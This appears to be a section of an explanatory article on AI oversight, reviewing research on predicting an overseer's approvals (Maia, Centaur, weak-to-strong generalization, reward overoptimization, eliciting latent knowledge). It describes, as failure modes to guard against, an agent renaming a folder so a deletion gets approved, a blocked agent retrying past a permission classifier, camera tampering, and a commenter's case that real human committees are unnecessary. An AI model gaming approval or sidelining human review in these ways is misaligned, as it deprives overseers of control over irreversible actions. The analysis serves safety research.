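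Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, with little change across ratings. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer to output the best move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of that gain remained when they trained the layer only on internal states from the highest rating, so the layer had not simply learned new chess from the low-rating states.

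Maia-2 therefore keeps information about the best move even when it predicts that a weak player will choose a different one. In the disk-space example, a predictor could likewise represent the archived copy of old_results and still predict that the developer will refuse. But Maia-2 learned this from a huge number of games in which weak players missed the best move. To teach a predictor the same thing, a permission log would need many cases where the developer lacked a fact that the model had.

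Search can also help once a model has learned how much weight people give its results. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) left Maia-3 unchanged and added a small network that learned from human games how to adjust Maia-3's probabilities, using Stockfish's evaluations of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. For players rated above 3000, accuracy on fast games rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The log penalty fell by 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 22% for those above 3000. Carlson traced these gains to the engine's evaluations by training matched versions without them. Most positions from players below 2800 had no evaluations, so the experiment can't show whether search would help predict weaker players.

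Maia got worse with search because it used the search to choose its answer, whereas Carlson's network used search as evidence about what a strong player would notice. A permission predictor could use a careful risk assessment as evidence in the same way, learning from the log that one overseer usually acts on such risks while another rarely does.

Chess has advantages for prediction that oversight lacks, since the board shows both players everything relevant, while the developer's screen may omit the archive and the log doesn't record that she is tired. Even so, it is hard to learn to predict individual players. Carlson describes an earlier method that needed at least 5,000 games from one player to gain 4 to 5 percentage points in accuracy, and did not work with about 1,000. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players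 with long records. But 20 games still contain several hundred moves, far more than the developer's sixty decisions, so a company would probably need to start from the pooled records of many developers.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues took a similar approach to psychology experiments in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the tokens that recorded a person's response counted towards the training penalty, so the model, Centaur, learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

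The researchers held back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from the training data in increasingly fundamental ways. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. The specialized models are established psychological models of particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
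| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (a choice among three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur typically gave a new participant's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. On logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still predicted people poorly, giving their actual responses a probability of about 19%, compared with about 15% for Llama.

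Centaur also predicted people better on Psych-201 tasks that were not part of its training, with an average effect of d = 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10, according to Binz and colleagues. Psych-201 is the larger collection on which ordinary post-training had made predictions worse, and Centaur's gain was, on average, larger than that loss. Fine-tuning on human choices is itself a form of post-training, so post-training doesn't have to reduce fidelity. But even after fine-tuning, larger models had no clear advantage on several tasks in the Ziems study.

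### How Centaur makes its predictions

Several critics argue that Centaur relies more on patterns in people's earlier responses than on the task. People often repeat a response or alternate between responses, so a model can predict many key presses without knowing what the keys mean. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat the specialized models when the input contained no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the choice history was removed.

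Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. It beat them on two when they left only the sequence of key presses. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it makes some use of the task description.

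Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model can deserve credit for predicting choices without deserving any for explaining them. If a developer has clicked "allow" forty times in a row, the streak is evidence about her next click, and a predictor should use it. Relying on the streak becomes a problem when she refuses for a reason that appears only in the request, such as a command that deletes live files. A tester can measure how much a predictor relies on streaks by removing the command from the prompt and checking how far accuracy falls, especially on the requests she refused.

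A second criticism is that a model that predicts people well from their past choices may not behave like them when it has no human choices to follow. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, give the example of a game with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swap. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most rounds, because players mostly repeat themselves. But if the program plays on its own, it may stay with the first machine indefinitely.

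Centaur had a version of this problem. It predicted the next choice in this game better than Llama did, although a simple learning formula, not people, had generated the choices. When Centaur played on its own, it never switched machines in some runs. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, a specialized model was better than Centaur at predicting people and at producing human-like errors.

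The two research groups disagree about another game, in which players are told how many choices they have left before they choose between options. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, Centaur did not adjust its choices to the number remaining. Both results may be correct, since different patterns of choices can earn similar average rewards.

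Guiomar and colleagues report that Centaur models performed near chance in the game with four buttons, far below people and no better than comparable Llama models. This doesn't contradict the gains on Psych-201, because the researchers had Centaur play the game rather than predict the next press of a person who was already playing. But the result suggests that fine-tuning on many human choices doesn't give a model a general human strategy that it can apply to an unfamiliar task.

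This weakness matters when a predictor replaces an overseer. While the developer still answers her own prompts, the log records her decisions, and each one can correct the model's next prediction. Once the model answers for her, the log records its decisions instead, and errors can build on each other. For example, the model might wrongly allow one deletion and then treat that as a sign that she allows deletions. A test that always supplies her real previous answer would not detect this, so the tester should also let the model answer a whole session and compare its pattern of approvals with hers.

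### Learning a population, learning a person

Training on people's choices has worked better for groups than for individuals. *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on records of economic games played by more than 68,000 people, along with personality tests and economics research. It then compared the distribution of the models' choices with the distribution of people's. In a game where one player decides how much money to share with another, the distance between the two distributions fell from 25.9 for the original 70-billion-parameter model to 6.1 for the fine-tuned one. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the distance was 25.5. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model was closer to people than its original in six of seven game roles, but not always closer than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The training data included the same kinds of games,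 so these results don't show how well the models would do on new kinds.

The same training improved predictions about individuals only slightly. The models predicted people's personality scores from their age, gender and race. The correlation with the real scores rose from about 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13, which still explains less than 2% of the variation in scores. Demographic facts may contain little information about personality. In the test on Psych-201, personal details in the prompt also barely improved predictions.

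More informative details about a person can help a model predict their choices if training teaches the model how to use them. Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Human Factor*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict people's answers to multiple-choice questions about conflicts, trust and risk, using inputs that included their trait scores from psychological questionnaires. On scenarios that were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 48% with 5 traits to 62% with 20, and then stopped rising. The original Llama model and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which received the same traits only in the prompt, barely improved with more traits.

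This result comes from a company's own data on volunteers, and many of the answers are people's own reports of what they did or would do. Still, it suggests that describing the developer as cautious may not help an ordinary model much until the model has learned from many people how a trait such as caution affects actual decisions.

### When the student doesn't copy its supervisor

So far, good training has meant that the model reproduces people's choices, including their mistakes. Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization instead train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope it will learn the task without learning the supervisor's errors.

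Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gives an upper limit. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

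(student − supervisor) / (upper limit − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the upper limit is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the upper limit. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap when it learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions.

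Larger students also agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students, even though all of them had trained on its labels. This is inverse scaling in predicting the supervisor, and it occurred even as the students got better at the task.

The students did much worse at reward modeling, where the correct answers are human preferences between ChatGPT responses. Of their tasks, this is the closest to predicting an overseer. Naive training on the weak labels recovered little of the performance gap.

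Burns and colleagues also warn that the experiment may understate how easily future models will copy their overseers' errors. GPT-4 may have learned little about how a small model goes wrong, but future models will have detailed representations of human behavior, including human mistakes. Maia and Centaur show that models can learn such mistakes when training rewards it. A capable model trained on an overseer's labels might therefore learn her errors more readily than GPT-4 learned GPT-2's.

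### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a student is more accurate than its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. Suppose that for each request x, the correct risk of losing needed files is f(x), the overseer's estimate is w(x), and the student's estimate after training on hers is s(x). Let d(a, b) be the average of (a(x) − b(x))² over all requests. The result is

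d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w).

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Squared differences measure both error and disagreement.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if the developer trains only the last linear layer of a network.
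- The correct function f is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to w over all requests, not just over a sample.

To derive the bound, start from the trained student s and move a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. The new function is s + t(f − s). It is a weighted average of s and f, so it belongs to the set. Since s is the closest function in the set to w, the new one can't be closer:

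d(s, w) ≤ d(s + t(f − s), w) = d(s, w) + 2t · E[(s − w)(f − s)] + t² · d(s, f),

where E is the average over requests. Subtracting d(s, w) from both sides and dividing by t leaves 0 ≤ 2E[(s − w)(f − s)] + t · d(s, f). As t shrinks to zero, the last term vanishes, so E[(s − w)(f − s)] can't be negative. Now write the supervisor's error as f − w = (f − s) + (s − w) and square it:

d(w, f) = d(s, f) + d(s, w) + 2E[(s − w)(f − s)] ≥ d(s, f) + d(s, w).

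Moving d(s, w) to the other side gives the bound.

If the overseer's error is 0.20 and a student disagrees with her by 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If a second student disagrees with her by 0.12, its error is at most 0.08. The second student predicts the overseer less well, but its maximum error on the files is lower. The first could still be more accurate, since these figures are only upper limits. So when an upgraded model predicts the overseer less well than its predecessor did, the reason may be that it judges the files better.

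The bound covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the overseer as closely as it can. Suppose she overrates the risk for every folder with "results" in its name. If the student can take account of backups but not names, it can't reproduce this error, so the error becomes part of their disagreement. If it can also use names, it may learn to make the same error. A student flexible enough to reproduce all her estimates would be ideal for predicting her, but it would have no disagreement with her, so the bound would guarantee no improvement.

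Charikar and colleagues extended the result to students that can't represent the truth exactly and see only a limited sample. If the best function available to the student has an error of ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so this term could easily cancel a guaranteed gain of 0.05. Another term is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

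*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) relaxes some of these conditions. It extends the result to a wider family of error measures, including the log penalties used to train classifiers, which brings the result closer to the case of a model that outputs the probability of "allow". It also replaces the convex set with mixtures of k strong models, which adds an error term that disappears as k grows.

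*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds for classification. The bounds imply that the student's performance depends heavily on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's errors. A developer who wants the student to judge risky commands better should therefore stop training early. If she wants it to predict her overseers' choices instead, she may gain from continuing as long as predictions on new requests improve.

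All of this assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the overseer, as does the question of whether the archive holds an exact copy of old_results. A model that disagrees with the developer about that may well be right. But the standard for whether she meant to authorize the deletion is her own considered answer, so a model that disagrees with that answer is wrong.

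## Deciding how far to rely on predicted approval

A predictor can be right about an overseer's decisions almost all the time and still predict approval for many of the actions she would refuse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the overseer would refuse 50 of them. The table compares three predictors.

| Predictor | Refusals predicted correctly (of 50) | Acceptable actions blocked (of 950) | Agreement with her | Unwanted actions let through |
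|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 50 |
| Moderate | 30 | 19 | 96.1% | 20 |
| Cautious | 45 | 60 | 93.5% | 5 |

A program that approves everything matches her decisions 95% of the time but stops none of the unwanted actions. The moderate predictor stops 60% of them, but its agreement rate is only 1.1 points higher, and it still lets 20 through. The cautious predictor lets only 5 through, but it matches her decisions less often than the program that approves everything.

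The best predictor for her depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If she loses a minute to each wrongful block and an hour to repairs after each wrongful approval, she loses 3,000, 1,219 and 360 minutes with the three predictors. If each mistake of either kind takes a minute, the moderate predictor is the best of the three, at 39 minutes. Agreement counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it is a poor measure when the actions include deleting files.

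### Choosing the best-looking action

The table assumes that the agent proposes the same actions whatever the predictor does. In many schemes, the system instead picks the action with the highest predicted approval, or trains an agent to produce such actions. This favors actions whose approval the predictor overestimates.

Suppose an overseer would rate each of 100 possible actions at 50 out of 100, and a model predicts these ratings with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the action with the highest predicted rating has a prediction of about 75, even though the overseer would give it 50. The predictions are unbiased across all the actions, but choosing the action with the highest prediction creates a bias.

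A more capable agent may search more actions. If it searches 10,000 instead of 100, the overstatement grows only from 2.5 to about 3.9 standard deviations. A new predictor with half the error would more than offset this increase.

If the actions differ in quality, choosing the best-looking one also finds better actions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If X is the real rating and the prediction x̂ adds an independent error Z that averages zero, and both are normally distributed, then

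E[X given x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the real ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points around 50, the fraction is one half. Of 100 actions, the one with the highest predicted rating then scores about 85 on the prediction and about 68 in reality, so choosing it gains 18 points instead of the predicted 35. Under these assumptions, considering more actions never makes the real result worse.

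In practice it can. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The score from the large reward model, which played the part of real approval, rose at first and then fell. One method was best-of-n, where the language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The real score followed

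R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α captures the early gains and β the later damage. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the real score is 1.18 at n = 100, peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000. The researchers settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

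They blame the fall mainly on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

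The effect of capability depends on whether the developer upgrades the reward model or the agent. Larger reward models reached higher real scores and had a smaller β. An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimized by about the same amount. The agent comparison covers only those two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for agents that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

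More human judgments allow more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest real score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. The preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so the rule still needs to be tested on human judgments.

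Selection also affects a permission classifier when a blocked agent tries again. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at something the user doesn't want, and each has a 17% chance of passing, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier missed unwanted actions in its early test. If the attempts are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one passes. Attempts at the same goal probably fail for similar reasons, which lowers that figure, but the agent also receives the reason for each block, which could raise it. Bringing in the user after three blocks in a row limits these repeated attempts.

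### Does it matter if the model misses human biases?

A model that fails to predict an overseer's biased choices may do no harm if the scheme needs her considered judgment. If the tired developer approves deleting the folder when the model predicted she would refuse, the prediction is wrong about her click but still matches the judgment she would stand by. On this view, training the model to reproduce her tired clicks would make it less useful for such a scheme.

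The opposing worry is that the model will act on approval that no real person would give. Suppose it predicts that a fully informed developer would allow the deletion because an archive holds a copy. The real developer might refuse even after an hour with all the facts, because she distrusts the archive or has promised a colleague not to touch the folder. If the model treats her refusal as one more bias, nothing she says can correct the model.

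Commenters argue both sides under a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about human oversight. One of them, Charlie, argues that people are too inconsistent to serve as the standard, so an AI system should learn a notion of human values that is robust to their inconsistency. He adds that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI good enough at predicting such systems could predict the verdict, and "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary". He thinks relying on the prediction may even be safer, because a real committee could be manipulated.

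Bridgers and colleagues ask how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. They accept that human input could decrease once tests have shown that they are, but expect some to remain necessary because values change and systems drift. They also hold that an action isn't in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions.

Charlie's conclusion follows if the prediction is accurate, but someone has to convene real committees to check that. Those committees would also have to review proposals that the AI chose for their high predicted approval, because selection makes the predictions least reliable for those proposals.

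The developer can correct a wrongful block more easily than a wrongful approval. A cautious scheme could therefore block an action if the model predicts that she would reject it on reflection, even if she would approve it without much thought. If the model predicts that she would approve an action on reflection but refuse it on the spot, the scheme could ask her before allowing it.

### When an accurate prediction is the problem

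Suppose the agent renames old_results to tmp_cache and then asks to delete it. The developer would click "allow", and a perfect predictor of her clicks would correctly predict that, but the files would still be gone.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of this problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another predicts how people would rate that video. The system searches for the sequence with the best predicted rating. That sequence might protect the diamond. But people would rate the video equally well if a picture in front of the camera made the diamond appear safe after a thief had taken it, so the system might instead choose actions that put a picture there.

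To predict the faked video, the first model must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter" that reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can give correct answers only for simple cases, so the reporter must generalize from those to the hard ones.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator reports what the model's internal states imply about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers match whenever people understand the situation, but differ when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to detect.

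Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 100 wrong. A perfect direct translator matches 99% of their answers and a perfect human simulator matches all of them, so training favors the simulator. Correcting the 100 answers would only produce a tie. Simulating people should also be easier for a more capable model, so higher fidelity can make this failure more likely.

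The chess network Maia-2 gives some reason for hope, because it kept information about the best move while predicting that a weak player would blunder. The researchers could recover that information because a chess engine can supply the best move for any position, but nobody has such answers for the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to detect a reporter that simulates a human. Such a reporter has to do much of the same computation as a model that predicts people, so a developer could check whether its internal states help another model predict human behavior. A positive result wouldn't be conclusive, because an honest reporter also needs to represent human concepts to answer in terms people understand.

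### Why choices can't separate values from biases

If the developer wants a model to act on her values and ignore her biases, it has to learn both. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that it can't do so from her choices alone, however long it watches her. The argument assumes that the model already predicts every choice perfectly, so better predictions wouldn't help.

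Let π be the person's full pattern of choices, R her values, and p the way she turns values into choices, including her biases, so that p(R) = π. The problem is to find p and R from π. For any R, some p produces exactly the observed choices.

The most striking case reverses her values. Define −p as the planner that does with any values what p would do with their opposites, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

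(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

On one account, the developer wants to keep her files and usually acts sensibly, but clicks carelessly when tired. On the reversed account, she wants to lose her files and is systematically bad at getting what she wants. Both accounts predict every click she makes, in any situation.

The reversed account sounds absurd, but scientists can't rule it out by their usual method of preferring the simpler account. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each account, and reversing both the planner and the values adds very little to that length. Another short program describes a person who values whatever she happens to do. On that account she has no biases, and she wanted to make even her sixtieth careless click.

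Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that a realistic account is longer than these because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. A preference for simplicity would therefore favor the wrong answer.

People can still judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. So they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behavior alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A developer makes one when she decides that her judgment after an hour's reflection counts as her real preference. That choice is reasonable, but she can't justify it from a log of clicks, and even answers given after reflection can change with the order of the questions.

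### Modeling what the overseer believes

A more modest assumption is that overseers approve of what they believe happened. Lang and Forré (2025) build on this assumption in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching the video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. With information about what they believed, the training software could have credited their approval to grasping the ball instead of hovering in front of it.

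In their mathematics, an overseer's rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she values it:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

An overseer's rating of a program depends on her values and the features she notices, while its true worth depends on the same values and the features it actually has. Suppose she values working code at 5 and a security hole at −8. If a program works but has a hole she misses, she rates it 5, though its true worth is −3. If she misses every hole, we can't learn from her ratings how much she minds them, and a reward model could fit those ratings perfectly while rewarding security holes.

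She rates another working program, spots the hole and gives it −3. The difference between the two ratings puts the value of a hole at −3 − 5 = −8. If the software has the information that she missed the hole in the first program, it can lower that program's score from 5 to −3. Her mistake then no longer distorts the training, even though nobody corrected her rating.

The calculation works only if the software has access to what she believed in each case. She must also have given enough varied ratings to determine the value of every feature, which requires her to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes.

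Nobody can list all of a real person's beliefs, so Lang and Forré propose using a capable model's internal states as the features. One copy of the model would process the material as the overseer understands it, and training would fit a simple formula that predicts her ratings from that copy's internal states. The developer would then apply the same formula to the internal states of a copy that represent what really happened. To give the first copy the overseer's blind spots, Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model.

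Nobody had tested the proposal when they published it, and they call imitating human beliefs its most precarious step. Earlier results suggest why. Asking a model to play a person often works poorly, and a weaker model's blind spots may differ from a human's. Weaker AI judges, for example, did not correct themselves during debates as people did. Modeling beliefs thus requires predicting what the overseer notices rather than what she approves.

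### Dividing cases between people and models

A system can rely on predictions for only some cases. Bridgers and colleagues discuss two ways to combine people and models. In rater assistance, a model helps a person judge, for example by pointing out flaws. In hybridization, people and models judge separately, and the software selects which judgment to use in each case, often based on the model's confidence.

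*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the paper behind the post, tested both on fact-checking, a task where the AI raters were more accurate than the human raters. Assistance made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the model alone. Assisted people and the model together did better than either alone only when the software also divided the cases by confidence.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of the 800 cases where it is confident and 60% of the 200 where it isn't, or 880 out of 1,000 in total. People are right on 80% of all the cases, and with help they are right on 75% of the 200 cases where the model is unsure. Sending them those 200 cases raises the total to 760 + 150 = 910, even though people are less accurate than the model overall.

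This depends on calibration, meaning that the model is more accurate when it is more confident. If an upgraded model is equally confident about everything, its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to send to people. If it becomes 80% accurate on the cases the old model was uncertain about, sending those cases to people lowers overall accuracy. The paper calls complementarity "a moving target" and recommends continuing to adjust both the threshold and the form of assistance.

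Predicting approval differs from checking facts because the standard is the developer's own considered answer. When a case is escalated to her, her quick answer may still be wrong, so the software should give her the time and information that the scheme assumes she has.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives the AI's answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of including a person. One precaution is to record the rater's verdict before showing her the model's.

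### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking another model to review the predictions is much cheaper than asking a person, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model predicts approval correctly for 900 of 1,000 actions. The second model would disagree with about 90 of the first model's 100 errors if their mistakes were independent, but with only 50 if they shared half of their mistakes.

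Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. In its simplest form, their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. The models that share half of their mistakes agree on 90%, which gives κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

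The researchers found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. In a test with nine judge models, each judge also gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This was partly because more accurate models resemble good judges, but a clear link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

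These models date from early 2025 or before, and they answered questions about facts and problems, not about overseers. If the pattern carries over, two newer models might agree that a developer would approve an action because they share a wrong idea of developers. Their agreement would be poor evidence that she would approve, but disagreement would still be a good reason to ask her. A small algorithm trained on her log may be a better second check than another large language model, because its mistakes probably have different causes.

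### A procedure for using predicted approval

The following steps assume that the developer has already chosen which of her judgments the model should predict.

1. Hold out real decisions. She should collect judgments of the chosen kind without showing anyone the model's prediction, and keep them out of its training and its prompts.

2. Test on the actions the system selects. Old logs don't contain the actions that an agent finds when it searches for high predicted approval, so the test needs a random sample of what the predictor has approved in use. If people review 300 approved actions and would have refused none, the true rate of unwanted approvals could still be as high as about 1%. With 1,000 approvals a day, that is 10 unwanted actions.

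3. Report refusals separately. The report should give the share of refusals that the model caught and the share of acceptable actions that it blocked, next to the results for a program that approves everything. If the test contains 50 refusals and the model catches 30, the standard error of the 60% is about 7 percentage points.

4. Investigate some approvals in full. A reviewer should check what happened to the files, not just whether the developer would have approved. Otherwise the test will count a renamed folder as a success.

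5. Retest after every change to the predictor, its prompt, its reasoning setting or the agent. Two predictors should face the same cases. A new agent needs new cases, because it may propose different actions and find different weaknesses in the same predictor. If training continues against a reward model, people should also supply fresh comparisons along the way. Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final real score, under simplifying assumptions.

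6. Send uncertain or costly cases to a person. If p is the probability that she would refuse, L the loss from a wrongful approval and c the cost of asking her, the software should ask when p × L > c.

Suppose asking takes one minute. If a wrongful deletion would destroy five hours of work, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a refusal is above 1 in 300. If restoring the files would take ten minutes, it should ask only when that chance is above 1 in 10. The agent can therefore avoid many questions by moving files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them.

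Few predictors are accurate enough to tell a probability of 1 in 300 from 1 in 1,000, so asking every time is safer for severe and irreversible actions. But the number of questions has to stay small, because the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. If the rule sends the developer too many requests in a day, the software should block the less urgent ones until morning.
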